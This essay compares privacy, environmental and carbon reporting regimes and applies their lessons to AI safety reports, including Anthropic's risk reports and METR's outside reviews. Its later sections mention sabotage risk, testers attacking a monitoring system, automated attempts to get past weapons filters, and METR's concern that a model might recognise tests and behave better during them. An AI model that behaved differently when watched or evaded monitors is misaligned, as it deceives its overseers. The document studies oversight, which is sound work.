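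The assessor starts by describing what information the system will collect, where it will go and who will see it. Next, the assessor works out what could go wrong, such as a theft of records or a later decision to use them for another purpose. The assessor then considers other designs and safeguards, and explains the agency's choice.

Instructions from the White House budget office also require the agency to identify the choices it made "as a result of performing the PIA". This is unusually useful because an honest answer would directly record how writing the assessment affected the agency's choices. AI safety reports could easily include the same question.

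Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies as well as governments. It applies when a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. If the risk would remain high even with safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts, and the regulator can forbid the project. American agencies face no similar check on their privacy assessments.

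### Two departments and the same kind of chip

Bamberger and Mulligan compared two US departments that had the same duty under the E-Government Act and wanted to use the same basic technology, radio-frequency identification (RFID). RFID puts a small chip in an object so that a reading device can collect the chip's data without touching it. This is convenient at a border crossing, but a stranger with such a device might also collect data from a traveller's pocket.

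In February 2005, the State Department proposed putting an RFID chip in American passports to hold the owner's photograph and the information printed on the data page. The department's seven-paragraph privacy assessment did not mention RFID, identify any risks the chip might create or discuss alternatives. In the proposed rule, the department rejected encryption because the chip would hold only what anyone could read on the page, but a person normally has to open a passport to read that page.

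Department officials were discussing the danger of "skimming", the secret reading of a chip from a distance, as early as January 2003, according to internal documents that outsiders later obtained. The department did not request tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. Someone in the department therefore had the information the assessment needed, but being required to write an assessment did not make the department include it.

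After outside criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, encryption and a code that limited access to authorised readers. These improvements were real but were a publication effect, and the programme started a year late. The department never properly considered whether a passport needed a radio chip.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to track when foreign visitors left the country by land, as part of a programme called US-VISIT. It proposed putting chips in visitors' arrival and departure forms. Each chip would carry only a number matching a record in a government database, and no personal data. The budget office's instructions did not require a privacy assessment for a system that held only foreigners' information, but the department wrote two, of eight and thirty-three pages. They described how data would move through the system and who could see it, and set out threats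 and safeguards in clear charts. The department's privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the final design.

The department abandoned the chips in February 2007. Tests had shown reliability problems, and the system could not confirm that the person leaving was the person who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessment, and the scrutiny that came with it, greatly helped to expose these failings. They may be right, but the system's engineers should have found the problem with identifying departing travelers even without a privacy assessment.

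### Why Homeland Security did better

The most visible difference between the departments was that Homeland Security had Nuala O'Connor Kelly as its chief privacy officer. The law that created the department also created her post, the first of its kind in the federal government. Kelly had worked on privacy in business and government, reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, and belonged to the senior leadership team. With Ridge's support, she kept the department and the White House from editing the privacy office's assessments. Colleagues found her concerns harder to ignore because she could also take them to Congress or the press.

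At the State Department, the senior official for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. The post was vacant for over a year after May 2005. Experienced civil servants handled the daily privacy work, but none had comparable authority.

Kelly had lawyers and technologists on staff and placed privacy officers in the department's operating divisions and in US-VISIT. Taylor describes NEPA bringing specialists into agencies in a similar way. A privacy officer on the project team can question a design before anyone has written the formal assessment.

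The third factor in Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation is an outside advisory committee of privacy and security experts, mostly from companies and universities. Kelly set it up in 2004 with Ridge's support. It met four times a year, chose its own topics and questioned officials from across the department. Officials who expect such questions have a reason to look for weaknesses in their plans beforehand, as the psychological research on accountability also suggests.

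The committee's part in this is less certain than Kelly's. The two US-VISIT assessments date from 2004, and the department didn't announce the committee's first members until February 2005, so the committee can't explain why those assessments were so thorough. It could have influenced the later review of the chips.

Comparing one project in each department can't rule out many other explanations. Homeland Security was a new department without settled habits, and its secretary cared about privacy. Some of the account of Kelly's work comes from an interview with Kelly, and one of the researchers was still waiting for the State Department to release its test results. Still, the two departments had the same legal duty and the same weak supervision from Congress and the White House, so the duty alone can't explain the difference.

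Later events support the emphasis on Kelly's position. The legal duty did not change, but Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, created a central policy office that took authority away from the privacy office. After Kelly resigned, the post of privacy officer stayed empty for ten months and then went to someone with less expertise and less interest in using its powers.

### Privacy assessments across governments

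Homeland Security's good work on US-VISIT was far from typical, even within the department. In figures that agencies reported for 2006, the department lacked a complete, current assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, compared with 16 percent across all agencies. The data seem unreliable, since the State Department reported assessments for 151 percent of its systems, which Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. A strong privacy officer may have improved one prominent project while most of the department's systems still lacked a complete, current assessment.

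The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the Senate that most of the State Department's privacy assessments were only one or two pages, while those at agencies such as Homeland Security were 25 to 35 pages long (CDT, 2008). It is hard to describe a large database and its risks in one or two pages, although the history of environmental statements shows that a long document can be as empty as a short one.

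Later reviews found similar problems. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined privacy programmes at 24 federal agencies. Most had written policies for their main privacy tasks, but many had not fully included privacy in their risk management. Many also gave the senior privacy role to an official with other responsibilities, as the State Department had done almost twenty years earlier. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring a dedicated senior privacy official at agencies without one. A 2007 audit by Canada's federal privacy commissioner found that departments sometimes completed an assessment well after a programme had begun, when the main choices had already been made.

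Researchers have not settled how often assessments change anything. In *Privacy impact assessments in the wild*, Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found contradictory results and frequent weaknesses in method. Only four of the studies followed assessments over time. Researchers who interview privacy officers once can learn whether the officers find the process useful, but not whether anyone kept the promised safeguards.

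### Assessing AI research and public algorithms

The closest test involving AI took place at Stanford University. Ethics boards at American universities protect people who take part in experiments, but generally do not consider how the results might affect the rest of society. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) tried a procedure that does, the Ethics and Society Review, with a university programme that funds AI research. Applicants had to state the risks their project could pose to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes. The programme did not release the money until the panel had finished.

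The pilot covered 41 proposals. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of the researchers who answered said the process had influenced their project's design. All the respondents said they would be willing to go through it again, which is encouraging because the process added a hurdle to getting funding.

The survey was small, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph about data. Some researchers may also have exaggerated to please colleagues who would read their next proposal. But the timing was close to ideal, because the applicants had not yet spent the money or built anything.

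Governments also use the method for their own software. Canada requires federal agencies to complete an **algorithmic impact assessment** before they use an automated system to make or support certain decisions about people. Officials answer questions about the system, its data and the consequences of its decisions, and the resulting score assigns the system to one of four levels. Systems at higher levels face stricter requirements, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision.

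This scoring creates the incentive that Karkkainen found in environmental law. An official who wants to avoid the stricter duties might limit what the system decides or answer the questions optimistically. Either would lower the score, so someone has to compare the answers with the working system before the score can count as evidence of safety.

### Timing, knowledge and the power to object

Projects usually changed most when their sponsors could still change them cheaply. Once an agency has chosen a road's route, an assessment can lead it to add a wildlife crossing but rarely to move the road. Late assessments of AI models probably have similar effects. A developer chooses what to train a model to do months before it writes the system card, and by then the release date leaves little time to reconsider. If the developer finds a risk at that stage, it is more likely to add a filter or restrict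 access than to build a different model. An assessment written when the company approved the training run could influence more decisions, but it would rest on less evidence about what the model could do.

The assessors also need to know enough about the project to recognise a bad estimate. In April 2010, explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people, and the well released almost five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In *Through Another's Eyes*, Doremus (2011) found that the responsible federal agency had badly misjudged the likelihood, size and consequences of a blowout in its environmental analysis. Several outside agencies reviewed that analysis without noticing the errors.

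These reviewers knew about the environment but not enough about the drilling technology. Doremus adds that they didn't grasp the importance of their task and could not focus on the parts of the analysis that mattered most. Agencies also tend to assume that if something has never gone wrong, it won't in future. This mistake would be especially easy to make about AI catastrophes. The article recommends requiring a frank description of the worst case, so that reviewers know where to look hardest.

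An agency can also lose its experts while still being required to write impact statements. According to FAS's *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*, federal permitting jobs have fallen by 20 to 30 percent since the start of 2025, and the losses include environmental scientists and data analysts. If Taylor was right about how NEPA worked, an agency that loses these people also loses much of the benefit of writing the statements, even if it finishes them all on time.

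Finally, someone has to be able to stop or change the project. The Stanford panel could delay funding, and a European regulator can forbid a use of data. American courts can't overrule an agency's environmental judgement, but they can make the agency wait until it has done the analysis properly, and delay is expensive enough that managers take the analysis seriously. The State Department's privacy staff had no comparable way to delay the passport.

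Giving assessors more independence has a drawback, however. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed sixteen people who worked on environmental assessments and sixteen who worked on cost-benefit analyses. Independent analysts were better able to challenge the decision their agency preferred, but there was a trade-off. Bamberger and Mulligan saw a similar tension in privacy work, because an officer who is independent of a project team is harder to integrate into it.

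An AI safety specialist on a model team will hear about plans early, but may depend on the team's manager for promotion. A reviewer in a separate department can object more freely, but may not see the plan until it is nearly finished. Kelly chose to have both, with privacy officers inside the projects and a central office that could take their concerns to the secretary.

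## Measuring what nobody had measured: pollution and carbon reporting

An environmental impact statement predicts what a project will do, while a pollution report gives the amount that a working factory has already released. In the United States in the 1980s, many companies had never added that amount up.

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,500 people. Two years later, Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies that included a little-noticed requirement for manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the **Toxics Release Inventory**. Most of the releases are routine and legal. Graham and Miller recount in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001) that neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in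 the idea at first, because giving people information seemed weak compared with legal limits and penalties.

### Where the number comes from

Often the data needed to calculate a company's figure was spread across several departments, and nobody had put it together. The law's sponsors had argued that companies only needed to hand over data they already had.

Suppose a furniture factory uses a solvent in its varnish. The purchasing office has invoices for 50,000 pounds of it. The warehouse still holds 4,000 pounds at the end of the year, and a waste contractor has taken away 16,000. None of the solvent stays in the finished furniture, so the other 30,000 pounds must have evaporated. The law lets a factory estimate its releases by this kind of subtraction instead of monitoring them. The factory reports the result to the government, and its manager also learns from the calculation that 30,000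 pounds of solvent the company paid for evaporated. Graham and Miller write that the inventory sometimes gave companies new information about their waste and revealed ways to become more efficient.

The law also required executives to add up the figures and sign the annual reports. Managers therefore had to look at the pollution from all their factories together, often for the first time. Even critics had underestimated the total. In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. The companies' own first reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds.

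### Monsanto's promise

Russell (1988), in *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink*, described how Monsanto, a St. Louis chemical company, prepared for the first reporting deadline, July 1, 1988. The company estimated that in 1987 it had released about 20 million pounds of listed chemicals into the air, 19 million into water and more than 43 million onto land, and had injected another 217 million into underground wells.

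Monsanto spent more than a year preparing. While technical staff worked out the figures, others made slide shows and videotapes and tested them on groups of local people. In late June, the company presented its totals to employees, neighbours and journalists, along with computer estimates that very little of the chemicals reached the surrounding community. It also promised to cut its air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1991. Its chairman, Richard Mahoney, said the emissions posed no health risk to people near the plants, but that "the public expects no less than a maximum effort to reduce emissions".

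If Mahoney meant that, Monsanto made its promise because it expected people to read the report, so the promise was mainly an effect of publication, even though it came before publication. Compiling the report still mattered, because a company can't sensibly promise to cut 90 percent of an unknown amount. The target was also convenient, since air emissions made up only about 7 percent of the pounds Monsanto reported and the promise didn't cover the underground wells.

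The public outcry that companies had feared and prepared for mostly hadn't come, at least not yet. A Monsanto manager called the reaction "kind of underwhelming", and chemical companies in Port Arthur, Texas, held a press lunch that hardly any reporters attended.

The promise seems to have led to real work. The Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists List Top Polluters* quotes a leader of the campaign group Citizen Action, who in 1991 credited Monsanto and a few other companies with "real actions to reduce toxic pollution", such as changing processes or installing new equipment. An environmental planning document from the chemical company Vista lists Monsanto's 90 percent goal next to a 50 percent goal from Union Carbide, so Vista's managers could compare their own plans with a rival's target.

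### Shareholders and the list of top polluters

The best-known evidence of a publication effect in this field is Konar and Cohen's *Information As Regulation* (1997), which looked at the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the inventory's figures became public. These companies later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Angry shareholders may have prompted managers to act, but a company whose figures shock investors probably also has a lot of pollution that is cheap to stop, so some of these companies might have made larger cuts anyway.

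Share prices can't be the whole explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when the EPA added chemicals to the list, and found that plants owned by privately held companies improved faster than those owned by publicly traded ones. Privately held companies have no share price to protect, but their neighbours can still read the inventory. Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster, perhaps because senior managers visited them more often and knew whom to ask about the figures.

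Reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years. Graham and Miller found many causes besides the inventory, which people often credit with the whole decline. The Clean Air Act of 1990 brought new controls on toxic air pollution. Three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in releases to rivers and other surface water. One had closed, another was producing less because demand was weak, and the third had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA.

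Executives who responded to the publicity usually wanted to get their company off the list of top polluters before the next list came out. They preferred to make quick changes, such as improving maintenance or swapping one chemical for another, rather than redesign a product or process. This may be one reason the decline slowed so much after 1993.

The inventory has no figures from before the first count, so it is little help in finding out what that count changed inside a company. If the manager of the furniture factory saw the first total in spring and bought lids for the varnish tanks that week, the official record would begin at a lower level.

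### A plan that stays in the building

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, passed in 1989, depends much less on outside readers. It requires companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals to report how much they use and, every two years, to write a plan for using less.

The Massachusetts Legislature required each plan to analyse the plant's current and expected use of toxic chemicals, and the waste and emissions that result. The plan must also name each new technology, procedure or training programme the plant will introduce, with the expected cost and savings, and give a schedule. The company keeps the full plan at the plant, where officials can ask to see it. A planner certified by MassDEP, the state's environmental agency, has to approve each plan, but the agency does not collect the plans for approval itself. The planner may be one of the company's own employees. Companies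 do not have to carry out the changes they identify, although MassDEP says that many do.

The furniture factory can complete its federal form by subtracting one number from another. For the Massachusetts plan, someone has to find out whether a water-based varnish would work, what new spraying equipment would cost and how much the factory would save on solvent. The manager may learn that the change would pay for itself in two years. The manager would then know that keeping the current varnish wastes money, even though nobody can force the change and no newspaper will print the calculation.

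Few pollution laws come closer to isolating the effect of writing than Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, because the public doesn't read the plans it requires. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), which helps run the programme, reports in its *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview* that companies covered by the law reduced their use of toxic chemicals by 66 percent between 1990 and 2016, their waste by 72 percent and their on-site releases by 92 percent. Some of the decline would have happened without any plans, because manufacturing changed a great deal in those 26 years. The figures also come from the companies themselves, and TURI (2026) warns that they may be incomplete or wrong. Few people would expect an environmental rule to save companies money, but an independent survey put the yearly savings from their projects at about $4.5 million, a small sum for a whole state's industry.

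Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, ran a fairer test by comparing plants in different states. Some states required plants to review their own production and set their own goals, without dictating the goals or how to reach them. Plants under these rules reduced their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Manufacturers in every state had to report to the federal inventory, so publicity about releases does not easily explain the difference.

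The planning rules may not be the only cause either. States that pass such laws probably care more about pollution and may press companies in other ways. Massachusetts also charges each company a yearly fee that depends partly on how many listed chemicals it uses, and it provides technical advisers who can suggest alternatives. A manager who gives up a solvent after writing a plan may have been responding to the fee or to an adviser's suggestion. Still, Bennear's comparison is the best evidence in this field that people act on plans they write mostly for themselves.

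Release figures can't show what happened in the meetings where people wrote the reports. For *Making a Difference* (2007), Carol Adams and Patty McNicholas worked alongside managers at a state-owned water organisation in Australia who were developing a sustainability report, which covers a company's effects on society and the environment. The managers struggled at first because they knew little about sustainability reporting, but they began to take sustainability into account in their planning. The researchers took part in the process, so they may have caused some of the change themselves.

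Wendy Stubbs and Colin Higgins (2014), in *Integrated Reporting and Internal Mechanisms of Change*, found more modest changes in interviews at 15 Australian organisations. These were early adopters of "integrated" reports, which combine financial information with social and environmental information. The organisations had gradually adjusted their internal processes and structures, but the new reports had not transformed how they worked. All of them had adopted the reports voluntarily, so organisations that write one only because they must would probably change even less.

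### Two years of counting in private

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program unintentionally created a two-year gap between measuring emissions and publishing them. The program began on January 1, 2010, and most commonly applies to sites that emit greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Companies sent the EPA their first reports by the end of September 2011, and the public saw the figures on January 11, 2012. Thousands of sites measured their emissions during those two years, and most had never disclosed them before.

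*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared industrial sites other than power plants in the United States with those in Canada, which already had a public reporting programme. After the American figures became public, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian sites. A cut of that size within a year or two is plausible because some improvements are quick. At Watervliet Arsenal in New York State, for example, engineers installed new controls and sensors on a boiler in three days and reduced its carbon dioxide emissions by 4 percent.

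The measuring stage matters more for the writing effect, but it was harder to study because the American sites had no greenhouse gas figures from before 2010. Tomar estimated them from carbon monoxide, which many of the sites had been reporting since 2008, because burning the same fuel under the same conditions gives off carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in constant proportions. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions when companies began measuring and reporting privately, with a plausible range from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of 11 percent.

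This is the most direct evidence against a writing effect in pollution reporting, because it suggests that seeing a number, even for the first time, did not by itself lead a company to cut emissions much. But the estimates are rough, and explained only 42 percent of the variation when Tomar checked them against actual figures. The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. A manager who first saw a complete yearly total in September 2011 and ordered a better burner would have reduced emissions in 2012, just when the figures became public.

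Another of Tomar's tests makes that second possibility less likely. When the EPA published the 2010 figures, managers could see whether their site produced more carbon dioxide than its rivals for a similar amount of work. Sites that compared badly in 2010 made larger cuts in 2012. A site's position in the 2011 figures, which existed but were not yet public, did not predict its cuts. If managers had been acting only on their own measurements, the newer figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

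Suppose a cement maker knows roughly how much cement a competitor sells in the same region. Once the competitor's emissions are public, the cement maker can work out that the other plant burns less fuel per ton and look for the reason. Anthropic likewise learned from another company's report when OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own cybersecurity evaluations.

Fear of new laws also seems to have played a part. Sites in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5 percent more than other American sites. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. When the EPA proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about the largest source of emissions. Most came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive, and none came from investors.

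### Old numbers in a more prominent place

Companies sometimes respond to a reporting rule even when it produces no new data. Since 2013, companies incorporated in the United Kingdom and listed on a major stock exchange have had to put their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many of their European plants already reported verified emissions to a public register, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to find out who owned each plant and add up the figures.

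*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used that register to compare companies under the British rule with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The emissions figures are unusually trustworthy because outside verifiers checked them the same way before and after the rule.

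Publication may not explain the whole effect, because a company's board has to approve the annual report, so the rule also put the total in front of the directors. The total was probably news to only some of them, since more than two-thirds of the British companies were already giving information to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues find the old management saying "what gets measured, also gets managed" plausible inside a company to the extent that the measure affects how the company judges and rewards its staff. By that reasoning, a figure that appears in a report but not in anyone's performance review is fairly easy to ignore.

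The American programme had a similar effect on power plants, whose emissions were public but hard to find before 2010. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) followed 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018. Plants in the programme lowered their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent relative to plants outside it. The drop was 10 percent at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that shareholders mattered more here than in Tomar's industries.

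Companies that owned plants both inside and outside the programme reduced emission rates at the plants that had to report, but rates at their other plants rose by 25 to 56 percent. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the study, explains that these companies appeared to have shifted production to smaller plants. The smaller plants produce much less electricity, so the increase only partly offset the improvement. The official reports would have shown only the improvement.

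An AI developer could do something similar without breaking any rule. If its safety report covers only released models, the company might give those models its best safeguards and staff, and neglect protections on models that only its employees use.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the American programme improved their carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, more than other companies did, but did not reduce their absolute emissions any more than the others. Tomar did find a fall in absolute emissions, but studied individual industrial sites and left out power plants, so the two results may describe different parts of the same companies.

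### Reductions that existed only on paper

A company can lower the number it reports without polluting less. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, a factory might call an activity "on-site recycling" one year and "in-process recovery" the next. Only the first counts as reportable waste, so the factory's reported waste falls even though it handles the chemical the same way. Graham and Miller cite a study of waste reported between 1991 and 1994, which found that half of the reductions were changes on paper like this one.

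Changes in method can also make a company look worse. In 1994, the paper industry adopted new ways of estimating how much methanol its mills released into the air, and some mills' figures rose tenfold. The increase did not mean that those mills were polluting ten times as much. Likewise, a company that looks cleaner because of a better estimate has not necessarily cut its pollution.

The reports left out some pollution. Citizen Action complained in 1991 that up to 2 billion pounds of hazardous emissions a year were missing because companies had sent the chemicals away for recycling or reuse. Companies could also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, whether or not the new one was safer.

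Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. They also looked at the first digits of the reported figures, because in many sets of real measurements, low first digits such as 1 are much more common than high ones. The figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow this pattern, which suggests that some companies had not reported those chemicals accurately.

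A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular company misreported. But nearly all the research on the inventory, including Bennear's comparison of planning rules, relies on the companies' own figures, so these doubts affect it. A company that has just written a plan to reduce its waste may also look harder for a favourable way to count it.

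The carbon studies are somewhat more reliable. When Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis with emissions calculated from the fuel each plant burned, the improvement was still about 4 percent, down from about 7 percent. Power companies have to buy their coal and gas, so fuel is harder to reclassify than waste such as used solvent.

### What an AI developer could count

Even an accurate count of pounds is a poor measure of danger, because a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a carcinogen. The effect on people also depends on how much of the chemical reaches them. The EPA warned that the inventory could not establish how much risk a particular source posed to public health. Graham and Miller point out that companies therefore had no incentive to deal with the most harmful releases first. Releases of suspected carcinogens fell faster than total releases between 1995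 and 1999, but releases of styrene and formaldehyde, two of the suspected carcinogens released in the largest amounts, rose by more than 20 percent.

Greenhouse gases are easier to measure, because scientists have an accepted way to convert different gases into a single figure for their effect on the climate. Downar and colleagues call them a relative exception among the social and environmental effects that companies report. Good labour practices, for example, have no commonly accepted measure, so it is difficult to show that a company has improved.

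Measuring catastrophic AI risk is much more like measuring labour practices than measuring carbon. A developer can count the conversations its filters did not check, or the hours expert testers needed to get past them. Both figures would be useful, but no formula converts them into a chance of catastrophe. If regulators ranked developers by the share of dangerous requests their models refused, a developer could improve its rank by blocking thousands of crude requests, even if its model still answered a few expert ones that mattered far more.

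The lack of a common unit also makes it harder for AI developers to learn from one another, and Tomar thought carbon reporting did much of its good through that kind of learning. A cement maker can compare its fuel use per ton with a competitor's. But if one AI developer calls its risk "very low" and another calls its own "low", the first may have better safeguards, or it may just have judged itself more leniently. Developers could compare narrower results, such as testing hours, if they agreed on who the testers should be and what counts as getting past a filter.

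The Massachusetts plan would be easier to adapt because it doesn't require anyone to put a number on the harm. A developer could list each safeguard it had considered, what it would cost, what it should prevent and when staff would finish it. A qualified person could check the plan, and the company could keep the full version in-house, though a regulator could ask to see it.

A factory that uses less solvent also spends less on solvent, so its manager has a reason to carry out a good plan for reducing it even if nobody checks. An AI safeguard usually costs money, slows the product down or annoys some customers, so an AI manager who wrote an equally careful plan would more often find that doing nothing was cheapest.

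## What a published report does to later decisions

Dropping a safeguard may still save an AI company money after it has published a safety report, but anyone who proposes it has to account for what the report says. Holden Karnofsky saw this at Anthropic after the company wrote its 2025 report on the weapons filters. Staff often had to decide whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters worked, and someone would point out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that increased risk, though it didn't forbid any particular change.

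Suppose a company states in its report that customers can use a model without the filters only after an identity check. A salesperson wants to exempt a large laboratory whose check will take another month. Without the report, the salesperson and an engineer might agree to this in a short conversation and think it too minor to mention. But a colleague can now quote the sentence about identity checks and ask how the next edition will describe the exemption. The salesperson can still go ahead, but someone will have to write that the company exempted a customer before completing its check, so waiting a month may seem more acceptable.

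If the report had said only that the company "carefully vets" such customers, nobody could show that the exception departed from it. Nobody would have to explain the exception if the company planned no further edition. Colleagues also have to know what the report says, so it helps that Anthropic shares the unredacted text widely among its staff. Much of the pressure comes from publication, because the awkward explanation is meant for outsiders, but employees apply it to one another in internal meetings.

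Karnofsky gave no example of a change that staff abandoned for this reason. They may sometimes have raised the point and then gone ahead. It is easier to see how earlier documents constrain later ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low "rather than very low" and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reason. If it had not published the earlier rating, Anthropic could have called the risk low without revealing that its estimate had risen.

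Specific wording also makes errors easier to correct. Three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. If the report had said only that the monitoring was "well tested", there would have been no precise claim to correct.

### Goals that the company grades in public

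A description of current safeguards gives a company little reason to build new ones. Anthropic uses its Frontier Safety Roadmap for that, and keeps a dated log of what happened to each goal. These are some of the results that Anthropic had published by October 19, 2026:

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how keeping customer data longer could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
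| Complete the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Find ways past the weapons filters at least as well as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved; retired October 19 |

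Anthropic's staff have debated whether the Roadmap can be as powerful as the old policy, which threatened a pause if safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic, though he calls it an open question. He thinks the old policy was powerful mostly because it set public goals that leadership backed, as the Roadmap does. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. Karnofsky also thinks realistic goals motivate people better, just as a runner may finish a 5K faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

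Anthropic's goal of getting past the weapons filters was unusually easy to grade. The company already paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and it promised to build an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It then compared an automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of filters, and the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. Anthropic judged the result itself, but readers can compare the test with the promise.

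The goal on Claude's constitution was vaguer, and the result was worse. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, and later acknowledged doing so less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped a routine check of training data, for the sensible reason that the check found nothing existing reviews had missed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording, so readers can see the shortfall. But Karnofsky's argument depends on whether anyone inside the company was embarrassed, which readers can't see.

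In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that goals Anthropic can revise are not commitments, and that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He says it promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

Anthropic also revised the old policy in May 2025, the month it activated its stronger protections. It amended a footnote about which thieves its security standard had to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. According to Anthropic's log, the new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

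Karnofsky replies that revising the policy is harder than it looks, since the 2026 rewrite took about a year of effort. That is probably true of a complete rewrite, but much less so of adding a footnote. A public goal seems to protect best against neglect or a single department's convenience, because a salesperson can't rewrite the Roadmap. It protects much less against a decision by the executives who have the power to change it.

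### Reviewers who read the full text

Employees can't hold a company to a report whose claims are vague or wrong, so it matters who checks the text. Two groups reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage: the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in its safety arguments, and the nonprofit METR. Anthropic let both read the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

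METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how an outside reviewer's question changed the report. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about whether training had distorted the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The review seems to have been essential here, since Anthropic had drafted the report without finding the problem.

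An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. METR added some issues between versions, so the lists don't match exactly, but the company clearly responded to many of the criticisms. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same account. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

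Neither group of reviewers could block publication. The core authors largely agreed with both reviews, according to Anthropic, but released the report without settling every disagreement.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was mainly concerned that the model might recognise tests and behave better during them. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to rely on that evidence, but a company doesn't have it yet when deciding whether to release a model.

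### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR was more critical of another report two months later. It examined the part of the February 2026 Risk Report about automated research, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by doing scientists' work for them. Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer informative because the model had become too good at them, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

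The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent, so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

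Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after these conversations, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its title named the danger level at issue, and respondents were asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers is a poor method even if everyone is polite. Lerner and Tetlock's research on accountability suggests that people who know which answer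 their audience wants tend to move towards it.

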